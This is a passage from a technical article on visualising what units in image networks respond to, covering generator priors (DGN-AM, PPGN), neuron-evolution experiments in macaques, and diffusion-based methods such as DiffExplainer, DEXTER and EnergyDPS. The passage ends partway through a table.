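The generator is one of the decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained with their three-part loss. It reconstructs ImageNet photographs from the activations of the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* explains that the discriminator received these activations along with the image, so it could also penalise a realistic image that did not match them.

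During training, every code came from a photograph. In DGN-AM the search invents the code, so Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty and a limit to keep it close to the codes of real photographs:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;\big(a(G(h))-\lambda\lVert h\rVert\big),\qquad 0\le h_i\le 3\sigma_i$$

They set λ to 0.005. They obtained σᵢ, the typical spread of entry i, by running validation photographs through CaffeNet. The lower limit is 0 because the layer sets negative totals to zero. They report that these limits, which they describe as a primitive prior on the code, improved the images substantially.

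The search then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random code h.
2. Generate the image G(h), run it through the network under study and read the unit's activation.
3. Use backpropagation to carry the gradient from the unit to the pixels, and then through G to the code.
4. Change the code to raise the activation, shrink it slightly because of the penalty, and move any entry outside its limits back to the nearest limit.
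5. Repeat for a set number of steps and output the last image.

Nguyen and colleagues chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping the one that produced the best-looking pictures. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was. A clear DGN-AM picture is therefore not necessarily the image that activates the unit most.

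They compared generators for four CaffeNet layers. Those for the third and fifth convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those for the first two fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The first fully connected layer worked best. In inversion, by contrast, earlier layers give more accurate reconstructions. The researchers attribute the difference to the small area of the image that each entry of a convolutional code affects. A real photograph's code already coordinates these areas, but a search has to adjust them separately, with no constraint on whether the picture contains one robin or four. They add that convolutional codes are much longer, which may make the search harder.

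### Class outputs and hidden units

For many CaffeNet classes, DGN-AM produced a single, centred object with natural colours, such as a table lamp, a lipstick or a brambling (a kind of finch). Earlier class images usually showed parts of an object scattered over the picture. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the class outputs capture an object's overall structure, which they had doubted in an earlier paper. This conclusion depends on the structure coming from the unit and not from the generator, which they tested by training networks on altered photographs.

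Pictures for other classes looked less like a standard example. Those for dog classes often showed patches of fur, and "school bus" produced a bus at the side of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues found that the object appeared in a standard view in 2% of the training photographs for school bus, 3% for tabby cat and 4% for Irish terrier, compared with 31% for table lamp and 49% for brambling. An untypical picture may therefore reflect variety in the class's training photographs.

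They also checked whether the generator was copying photographs. For a sample of synthetic images, they looked for the closest training photograph of the same class, measuring distance in the pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of copying.

For hidden units, DGN-AM often indicated the same feature as an earlier method that started from averages of real photographs and penalised total variation. DGN-AM gave more realistic colours and textures without using such averages, but it drew the faces of people and other animals badly. For units in the fully connected layers of a scene classifier, the pictures tended to blend several objects, so some units were still hard to name despite the more realistic prior.

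That scene classifier, an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of place, also allowed a comparison with real images. Other researchers had already located what activates its units by sliding a patch over photographs and recording where the activation dropped, and people had then labelled the highlighted regions. DGN-AM's pictures for the fifth layer led to similar conclusions and sometimes added to them. For example, a unit that people had labelled as detecting TV screens also responded to people on TV.

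The generator was trained only on ImageNet, yet its pictures for the scene classifier were as convincing as those for CaffeNet. Its pictures were worse for networks with a different architecture, GoogLeNet and especially ResNet-50. The researchers could not tell whether this was because these networks differed from the one the generator had learned to invert, or because gradients pass less easily through deeper networks. A difference between the pictures for two networks may therefore come from the method, so DGN-AM is not a reliable way to compare architectures.

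Searches with DGN-AM did suggest weaknesses in networks that researchers then confirmed on real data. For each output of a video classifier, the researchers produced a sequence of 160 images, and the frames did not follow on from one another. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the classifier's decisions barely changed. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for an image that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned trees and branches with no bird. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network still included one in its caption.

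### Many starting points, one kind of picture

DGN-AM usually returned nearly the same picture from different random codes. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it drew close-ups of two or three flowers against a green background. These resembled the nine training photographs that most activate the class output, while randomly chosen cardoon photographs were much more varied.

Nguyen and colleagues got some variety by activating two units at once. Simply adding their activations often let the easier unit dominate, so they also penalised the difference:

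$$\max_h\;a_1(G(h))+a_2(G(h))-\lambda\lVert h\rVert-\gamma\,|a_1(G(h))-a_2(G(h))|$$

Pairing "candles" with "prison" gave a prison at night, and pairing it with "American lobster" gave people eating lobster from a plate. Such pictures show more of the images a unit responds to, but someone has to choose the second unit, and that choice affects what appears.

### From maximising to sampling

Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGNs) aim to draw many different images from a probability distribution instead of finding one image with a high activation. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and p(y=c|x) the probability that a classifier assigns to class c. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of natural images that belong to class c is

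$$p(x\mid y=c)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y=c\mid x)}{p(y=c)}$$

Nguyen and colleagues based their sampler on the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly moves towards higher probability and adds random noise. The direction of the move is the gradient of log p(x|y=c). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and p(y=c) drops out because it does not depend on x. The update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon_1\frac{\partial\log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}+\varepsilon_2\frac{\partial\log p(y=c\mid x_t)}{\partial x_t}+N(0,\varepsilon_3^2)$$

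The prior term, with weight ε₁, moves the image towards natural images of any kind. The condition term, with weight ε₂, moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class c. The last term is random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which helps the search move from one kind of image to another.

The original algorithm ties the step size to the amount of noise and rejects some steps after comparing probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues left out the rejections, which would require the value of p(x), and set the three weights separately because this worked better. Their method therefore only approximates sampling from p(x|y=c).

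The framework also helps explain why early searches worked better with a class's raw score S than with its softmax probability P. The gradients of the probability and of its logarithm are

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x}=P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_iP_i\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\log P_c}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_iP_i\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x}$$

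At the start of a search P_c is close to zero, so the gradient of the probability almost vanishes. Taking the logarithm removes the factor of P_c, and the gradient still depends on the other classes. The sampler also requires the logarithm, and it worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that the earlier failures may have occurred because the optimisation was difficult, a possibility Olah and colleagues also raised in 2017.

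### A denoiser as the source of the prior term

The prior term needs only the gradient of log p(x), and a denoising autoencoder can estimate it. This is a network R that receives an image with added noise and learns to return the clean one. If the noise is Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ and the loss is squared error, then

$$\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial x}\approx\frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

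Squared error again favours an average, here of the clean images that could have produced the noisy input. This average lies closer to where natural images are common, so R moves its input in the direction in which p(x) increases. Vincent proved a version of this result for one form of autoencoder in 2011, and Alain and Bengio (2012) extended it to a very large family in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) points out that nobody had previously known whether such networks captured the whole distribution of their inputs or only some aspects of it.

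In the two-pixel example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect denoiser given (1.5, 0.5) returns about (1.88, 0). The difference is (0.38, −0.5), so the prior term brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which moves the image towards (2, 0). At (1, 1), which is equally far from all three natural images, the denoiser returns their average, weighted by how common each one is, which is (0.4, 0.2). The prior term pulls towards the blank image because it is the most common, and the condition term has to counteract that pull.

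### Earlier methods as special cases

Nguyen and colleagues show that different values of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) reproduce several earlier methods. With (0, 1, 0), the update follows only the class gradient, as in the searches that found fooling images. This amounts to assuming that all images, including noise, are equally likely.

A penalty on the image's overall strength corresponds to a Gaussian p(x) centred on zero. The gradient of its logarithm is proportional to −x, so with weights (λ, 1, 0) the update becomes

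$$x_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)x_t+\frac{\partial\log p(y=c\mid x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Each step shrinks the pixel values a little and then follows the class gradient. Methods that use blurring or jitter replace the shrinking with a general operation r(x_t). DGN-AM applies the Gaussian case to the code, with (1 − λ)h_t in place of (1 − λ)x_t. None of these methods adds noise, so any variety comes from the starting point. The framework requires the log-probability, so searches that used the raw class score match it only approximately.

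### Five variants and their scores

Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with four versions that learn the prior term. They judged by eye how good the images were and how quickly a long run moved from one image to a clearly different one.

| Variant | What the search changes | Prior term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Denoiser for images | Blurry, with little change over hundreds of steps |
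| DGN-AM | Code | Simple Gaussian or none | Good images, but the same one after many steps |
| PPGN-h | Code | Separate denoiser for codes | Faster change than PPGN-x, images like DGN-AM's |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | Better images and much faster change |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | Best images, slightly slower change |

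PPGN-h used a fully connected denoiser with seven hidden layers, which apparently modelled the codes poorly. The joint versions make the denoiser from parts that already exist. The generator turns a code into an image, and the encoder E, which is AlexNet up to its first fully connected layer, turns that image back into a code. The update is

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\varepsilon_1\big(E(G(h_t))-h_t\big)+\varepsilon_2\frac{\partial\log p(y=c\mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}+N(0,\varepsilon_3^2)$$

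If h_t is an unlikely code, the generator tends to produce a more realistic image than the code describes, so encoding that image gives a more plausible code, E(G(h_t)). The prior term moves h_t towards this code.

Nguyen and colleagues preferred the noiseless version, with weights (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷). Its generator has the same design and three-part loss as DGN-AM's. They compared it with DGN-AM run with the same tiny amount of noise and no prior term, so its greater variety must come from the learned prior term. A much larger ε₁ made the images generic and unrelated to the class.

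This version is further from the theory than the others because its autoencoder was trained without noise, so the result about the gradient of log p does not strictly apply, and because the search adds almost no noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that the pair was still robust to random changes to the code of up to 20% of its mean activation. The version's success shows that the prior term is useful in practice, but it is not guaranteed to generate pictures in the proportions that p(x|y=c) specifies.

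Only the noiseless version has numerical scores. In the table below, accuracy is the share of images that a separate Inception classifier assigned to the intended class. The Inception score rises when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Similarity compares images within a class, so lower values mean more variety. The last column counts the classes that are more varied than the least varied ImageNet class. AC-GAN, which also generates images by class, had previously produced the largest ImageNet images.

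| Images | Size in pixels | Accuracy | Inception score | Similarity | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 of 1,000 |

These results were strong for 2016, but diffusion models have since made generated images far more realistic. PPGN images were clearly less varied and less recognisable than photographs. At the same image size, PPGN was much more accurate than AC-GAN, but fewer of its classes were sufficiently varied. The scores measure how well the system generates images of a class, not whether those images show what a unit has learned.

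The greater variety is most useful for hidden units. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten searches of 200 steps for a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. They kept images for which the unit's softmax share among the channels at the same position was at least 0.97. The results included human faces from various angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets, a wider range than a single face image would have suggested.

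They also replaced the classifier with a captioning network, and the generator produced reasonable images for many captions, including different ones for a red car and a blue car. It did poorly on people and giraffes, which are not among its training categories. Some searches returned unrecognisable images that scored highly for the caption. Using a generator makes such fooling images less likely, but they can still occur because some codes produce unrealistic pictures.

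### Searching for images that activate real neurons

The network under study can also be part of a brain. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) paired the generator for CaffeNet's first fully connected layer with neurons in macaque monkeys. They recorded mainly from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes.

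Researchers can measure a neuron's response but cannot backpropagate through it, so Ponce and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with a genetic algorithm. Each experiment began with 40 codes for random grey textures. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded how often the neuron fired. The algorithm kept the ten best codes and produced 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering codes from the previous round, favouring those that had drawn strong responses. Each experiment lasted one to three hours and up to 250 rounds.

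Ponce and colleagues first tested the procedure on CaffeNet, using 100 random units from each of four layers. Most evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The genetic algorithm therefore does not need gradients to find images that activate a unit very strongly, at least in an artificial network.

They then ran 46 experiments on single neurons or small groups in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys. In 45 experiments, the response to the synthetic images rose significantly, while the response to a fixed set of reference images stayed the same or fell slightly. The strongest synthetic image produced a significantly larger response than the strongest reference image in 24 experiments, and a significantly smaller one in 1. The reference sets were small compared with ImageNet, so better natural images may exist.

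In two cases, the synthetic images agreed with responses to natural images. For one neuron, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots, with similar results on different days. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded best to the faces and torsos of monkeys, and five of its top ten images showed a monkey's head and torso. For another site, the search produced something like a person in a mask and gown, and the site responded slightly more to photographs of a masked animal-care worker whom the monkeys saw every day.

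Ponce and colleagues checked the search against a known property of neurons in the primary visual cortex, their preference for edges of particular orientations. They measured these preferences separately with striped patterns. The orientations in the evolved images correlated with the measured preferences at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether an evolved image predicts how a neuron responds to new photographs. They used CaffeNet-style codes to select natural images that were close to the evolved image, at a middle distance from it or far from it, and showed them in the same recording session. The closest images produced stronger responses than the other two groups, and the evolved images produced the strongest of all. The evolved image therefore helps predict the neuron's responses to images outside the search that produced it. They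 add that this does not mean the generator's code is the best description of such neurons.

Many of the evolved images did not resemble any identifiable object. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator can produce such images because parts of its code space lie outside its training data. The generator is therefore a weaker guarantee of realism, but the search can find patterns that no photograph contains. Because evolution experiments on live animals are slow, Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, used units in convolutional networks in place of neurons to evaluate the method more systematically.

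The responses to real photographs can be just as hard to summarise. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Its preferred feature may be a shape that appears in all three and has no everyday name. An unidentifiable synthetic image could then show that feature more accurately than a realistic one.

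## Diffusion models as the prior

The generators that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 produced poor images of people and other animals, and often produced the same kind of image. Diffusion models generate far more realistic and varied images, and researchers now use them as plug-and-play priors in much the same way.

A diffusion model generates an image from random noise. At each step, its network predicts the clean image behind the noise, and the algorithm moves part of the way towards this prediction and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The move is towards more probable images, so it plays the same role as the prior term in PPGN's update. To visualise a unit in another network, the algorithm also uses that network's gradient at each step to change the image slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation. PPGN-x combined the same two terms, but its denoiser handled only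 one level of noise. Because a diffusion model handles many levels, the gradient can influence the kind of image before the details appear.

Many diffusion models also take a text prompt. Instead of steering the image directly during denoising, a researcher can leave the denoising unchanged and search for a prompt whose images activate the chosen unit in the network under study.

### Searching for a prompt

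Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, searched for prompts. They used a latent diffusion model, the kind that works on a compressed version of the image. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that influence every denoising step. All the networks keep their weights, and the search changes only the vectors that stand for words in the prompt:

$$t^*=\arg\max_t\;\mathbb E_z\big[s(G(z,t))\big]$$

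Here s(x) is the unit's activation on image x, z is the starting noise, and G is the whole process that turns noise and a prompt t into an image. If the search used the same noise throughout, the prompt would work only for that noise. DiffExplainer therefore draws a new z at every step, and the finished prompt gives a different image for each z. Ordinary diffusion can take hundreds of steps, and backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of computation, so Pennisi and colleagues used a faster variant that needs fewer than ten.

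The result is a soft prompt, whose vectors need not correspond to real words. A researcher can still fix part of it, for example by starting it with "the shape of" to search for shapes that activate the unit.

Pennisi and colleagues also used the method to look for spurious features, such as a background that raises a class score although it isn't part of the object. For each class, they took the five most important features in the layer before the output. For each feature, they searched for a prompt that raised both its activation and the class's probability, then generated ten images. Two other networks located the class's object in the images and marked its pixels. They counted a feature as spurious if the object took up too little of the images on average. For "padlock" in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input, the method generated a wood pattern with no padlock.

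This test needs no human labels, but it assumes that the object would appear if the feature responded to it. DiffExplainer's pictures are often abstract patterns, according to a later paper by largely the same group. Such a pattern may contain no recognisable padlock even if the feature responds to padlocks.

### From images to written reports

The later paper, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replaces soft prompts with real words. Its search works as follows:

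1. Start with a sentence that has blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. Give the sentence to BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, and put one adjustable vector in front of it.
3. Choose a word for each blank from BERT's scores and look it up in CLIP's vocabulary.
4. Generate an image from the completed sentence with Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model.
5. Run the image through the classifier, carry the gradient back to the adjustable vector, and change it to raise the activation.

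Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient. DEXTER therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which picks a single word but uses the gradient of a smooth version of the choice. The signal that reached the vector was still too weak, so Carnemolla and colleagues recorded the word with the best average result so far for each blank and trained the vector to make BERT predict that word. This raised the share of images that the classifier put in the intended class from 12% to 75%.

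To explain a class, DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, captions each one, and another instance of the same model turns the captions into a report that ends with a judgement on whether the class is biased. The process uses no photographs and takes about ten minutes per class, nearly all of it spent on the prompt search.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers with a known bias. They trained two versions of a network to distinguish faces of people in their twenties from faces of people in their fifties, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The report on the biased network's younger class listed a slight excess of men, but only after skin tone and facial features. The report on its older class listed a majority of women, along with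 lighter skin and faces that looked too young. For the balanced network, the reports' conclusion was that neither class was biased.

The researchers had not introduced a bias in skin tone. The classifier may have learned one anyway, but Stable Diffusion's tendencies or the captions could also explain the apparent bias, and the report alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

DEXTER also compared four ImageNet classifiers. It flagged the class "jeep" as biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the version trained to resist small changes to its input. It flagged "baseball player" as biased in all four networks, which suggests a problem with the dataset. For a classifier that separates land birds from water birds, the search produced "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. All eight words describe surroundings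 rather than birds, and most of the training photographs showed birds in their usual habitat.

Carnemolla and colleagues used the bird words to sort the training photographs into groups, such as water birds on land, and retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 92.4% for the best competing method. DEXTER needed photographs only for the sorting and retraining, while the competing methods also needed them to discover the groups.

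### How well DEXTER's reports hold up

A hundred people recruited online rated how well the reports on the face classifiers identified the presence or absence of gender bias, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5. But they knew from the question whether the classifier had a gender bias, so the ratings don't show that a reader would have discovered this from the report.

A more direct test checked whether the reports mention things that matter to the classifier. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers generated 100 images from the class name alone and another 100 from the name plus the main visual cue in DEXTER's report. On average, the classifier put 65% of images in the right class without the cue and 81% with it. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 3. The largest fall was 17 percentage points for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing.

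This is good evidence that most of the cues are not inventions of the language model, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on them, because a cue can also help Stable Diffusion draw the intended object. For "puck", the class name alone produced no correctly classified images, and adding the cue raised the share to 79%. Part of that gain may come from the cue specifying which kind of puck to draw.

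DEXTER's prompts also did better than the class name alone, mainly for classes with spurious features. In half of the 30 classes, human annotators had judged all five of the most important features to be spurious. For these classes, the share of correctly classified images was 63% with DEXTER's prompts and 43% with the class name. For the other half, where all five features belonged to the object, the shares were 88% and 86%. This pattern would be expected if the search adds the background or context that the classifier relies on.

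Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the other networks in the pipeline bias the result by starting some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final scores were about the same. The search can evidently recover from a bad start, but Stable Diffusion's own associations influence every image, whatever the first word is.

### The tilted distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnergyDPS, which uses no prompt. The method is meant to generate a whole set of images that activate a unit, starting from a definition of what that set should be.

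Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and q(x) its probability in the set. Zhou and colleagues ask for two things. The average activation over q should be at least m, and q should otherwise stay as close to p as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\,\big(\log q(x)-\log p(x)\big)$$

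If natural images already have an average activation of m or more, the best choice is p itself. Otherwise, it is the tilted distribution

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. The number β sets how fast the factor grows, and a larger β gives a higher average activation.

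To see why no other distribution is closer, take the logarithm of the formula for q_β and substitute it into the divergence. For any q,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_q[s]-\log Z$$

We choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. The last two terms are then the same for every q with this average, so only the first can differ. This term is never negative and is zero only when q is q_β. A q with a higher average activation also does worse than q_β, because β is positive and so the middle term is larger.

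In the two-pixel example, both natural images with one bright pixel have an activation of 2, so for β = 1 their probabilities are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39. The blank image has an activation of 0, so its weight stays at 0.7. Dividing the weights 0.7, 1.48 and 0.74 by their sum of 2.92 gives the middle row of the table.

| β | (0,0) | (2,0) | (0,2) | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.6 |
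| 1 | 24% | 51% | 25% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 64% | 32% | 1.92 |

The images (1,1) and (2,2), which earlier searches returned, never appear because their natural probability is zero. The image (2,0) remains twice as common as (0,2), as it is among natural images. With a large β, the blank image almost never appears and the result approaches the natural pre-image of 2. With β = 1, nearly a quarter of the images don't activate the unit, since the requirement applies only to the average.

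Collecting dataset examples instead means keeping only images that exceed a threshold. A disadvantage is that a small change in the threshold can remove some images completely, while a small change in β only adjusts their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on an artificial distribution of points in a plane, matching the average activation. The tilted distribution stayed closer to the original at all three levels they tested.

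### Steering during denoising

EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model as the prior p. It adapts diffusion posterior sampling, a method for restoring damaged images, and needs no further training.

The model's noise levels run from i = N, where the image is pure noise, down to 0. The noisy image x_i consists of a clean image scaled by √ᾱ_i plus noise with variance 1 − ᾱ_i. At each level, the network estimates u_θ(x_i, i), the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, and from it the algorithm predicts the clean image:

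$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_i+(1-\bar\alpha_i)\,u_\theta(x_i,i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

An ordinary denoising step then produces a slightly less noisy image x′. EnergyDPS adds the gradient of the unit's activation:

$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0)$$

The constant ζ_i sets the step size. The algorithm measures the activation on the predicted clean image because the network under study was trained on clean images, and its response to noise would mean little. The algorithm then backpropagates the gradient through both the network under study and the denoiser.

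Backpropagating through the denoiser changes the gradient, as it does with a generator. In the two-pixel example, the unit's own gradient raises both pixels equally. At the start of denoising, when the noise hides everything, the gradient backpropagated through a perfect denoiser is twice as large for the first pixel as for the second, because (2,0) is twice as common as (0,2).

The steering is approximate. An exact method would average exp(βs) over every clean image that could have produced x_i, but EnergyDPS uses the activation of one predicted image. At the start of the two-pixel example, with β = 1, this makes the push about 9% weaker than it should be but doesn't change its direction. The error may be larger for a deep network, because the predictions are blurred at high noise levels. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact version samples from the tilted distribution and describe their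 own method as an approximation to it. Another network could learn the exact correction, but it would have to be retrained for each feature and each β.

Their experiments also switch off the steering whenever the activation exceeds a set limit. This avoids extreme images but again departs from the formula, because the tilted distribution has no such limit.

### The DINOv3 experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers, using a million ImageNet images, and chose 100 features at random from those with high activations. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which holds an image's frequencies fixed, and with DiffExplainer, using five adjustable vectors in its prompt. They tuned each method to reach activations similar to those of the top dataset examples.

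They scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality. They also arranged four pictures of each feature in a grid and showed it to four people and two AI models without naming the method. Each rater described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one).

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
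|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human average as reported | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, average of all four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The paper's main human scores equal the average of the first three people's ratings, not all four. Including the fourth person's ratings gives the figures in the next row and moves MACO ahead of DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS leads either way.

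Each of the four raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but they disagreed about how much better it was. One rater's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. With so few raters, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper is also a preprint by the method's developers, who call the rating study a pilot.

The automatic scores are weaker evidence because they measure how good an image looks, which favours a method whose pictures come from a diffusion model trained on photographs. Even so, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer are almost tied on NRQM. The clarity scale also partly measures realism, because its wording includes "visually informative" images. A realistic set of pictures could suggest a clear concept that differs slightly from what the feature responds to, and the study had no correct answers to check the descriptions against.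 Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural-looking evidence that is important to the network.

GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS pictures of 100 random neurons an average rating of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for pictures of the autoencoder features. This supports the idea that features are better units to visualise than neurons, although the ratings came from only one AI model.

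EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO but less than half as long as DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet for a feature's strongest examples took more than an hour.

### What a prompt can express

Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts restrict what a visualisation can show, because a prompt can only produce the distributions of images that the diffusion model associates with some text. If the tilted distribution isn't among them, the best prompt with the same average activation must give a distribution further from natural images than the tilted distribution is. The difference is at least the divergence of the prompt's distribution from the tilted one.

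In the two-pixel example, suppose a prompt can only control how often the generator draws (2,0) instead of a blank image. To reach an average activation of 1.52, the generator has to draw (2,0) 76% of the time. The divergence from natural images is then 0.76, compared with 0.45 for the tilted distribution, and the image (0,2) never appears. A viewer would conclude that the unit responds only to the first pixel.

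This follows for any restricted set of distributions, but it doesn't establish how much real prompts lose. DiffExplainer's soft prompts are not limited to real words, so the restriction should be weaker than for DEXTER. In the DINOv3 experiment, DiffExplainer reached nearly the same activation as the other methods, but its pictures often seemed to show something different from the dataset examples. Zhou and colleagues show DEXTER's results for only one feature, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best activation on this feature was 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

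The comparison with DiffExplainer doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the two methods used different diffusion models. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, the same dataset that supplied the features. Zhou and colleagues regard Stable Diffusion as the stronger model, so they consider the comparison conservative. But a model trained on ImageNet may be better suited to these features. Running EnergyDPS and a prompt search on the same diffusion model would settle this.

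Zhou and colleagues also tested adding text to direct steering. They guided EnergyDPS with both a feature and a description of a great white shark, and kept the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. As they increased the influence of the description, the pictures changed completely. They conclude that an outside goal can take over the visualisation. The result also shows that a high activation leaves much of the picture undetermined, even when the method uses no text.

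Carnemolla and colleagues see text as an advantage because people often find activation-maximisation images hard to interpret. Words such as "fence" and "harbor" name a possible bias directly, and researchers can use them to search a collection of photographs. With EnergyDPS, viewers have to describe the images themselves, as its raters did.

In the user study of DEXTER's images, participants compared generated images with the parts of real photographs that activate a feature. They more often found a match in objects or setting with DEXTER, and in shape, colour or texture with DiffExplainer. This suggests that prompts are best suited to class outputs, which already have names and often depend on backgrounds that are easy to describe. Zhou and colleagues accept that text guidance is appropriate for explaining a named class. Direct steering makes fewer assumptions about a middle-layer feature,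 which may respond to a texture or arrangement that has no name.

### Features inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the network under study. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, using an existing sparse autoencoder for one of its layers. Researchers had previously studied such features by collecting images that activated them or by amplifying them during generation, which is called steering. Steering shows a feature's effect on the output, whereas activation maximisation is used to find what activates the feature.

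A feature may have different roles early and late in denoising, so the method runs a separate search for each of up to three stages where the feature is most often among the strongest. Each search changes the compressed image instead of the pixels. In some runs, it also adds the usual amount of noise for that stage, because a clean image would be an unusual input there. Adding noise improved some pictures and spoiled others.

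The search worked only from a suitable starting image. When it started from random noise, it produced more noise for every unit tested. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore started from an image that the model had generated with the feature amplified. They also added jitter and penalties that keep the compressed image within its normal range.

For one feature, the search repeatedly produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that had activated this feature most showed many different subjects and shared only this diagonal arrangement. The search raised the activation to as much as 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the search must have added it. For another feature, the search produced human figures at two of the three stages tested, and the dataset images that activated that feature most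 also contained people.

When Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the search on single channels of the layer instead, the pictures were harder to interpret. One channel's picture mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were all animals, but of several species. They tested only one layer of one model, judged all the results by eye and chose the settings by comparing pictures. The examples show that the method can work, but they don't establish how often it does.

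## How much of the picture comes from the prior

Many inputs satisfy the network equally well, and the prior determines which of them appears in the picture. Any detail the network does not constrain therefore comes from the prior, and a viewer cannot tell from the finished picture which details those are. This objection applies to all of these methods, and a good generator can produce a convincing object for almost any unit.

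In the two-pixel example, the unit, a(x) = x₁ + x₂, and the target activation of 2 stayed the same, but the answers differed.

| Prior | Image | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
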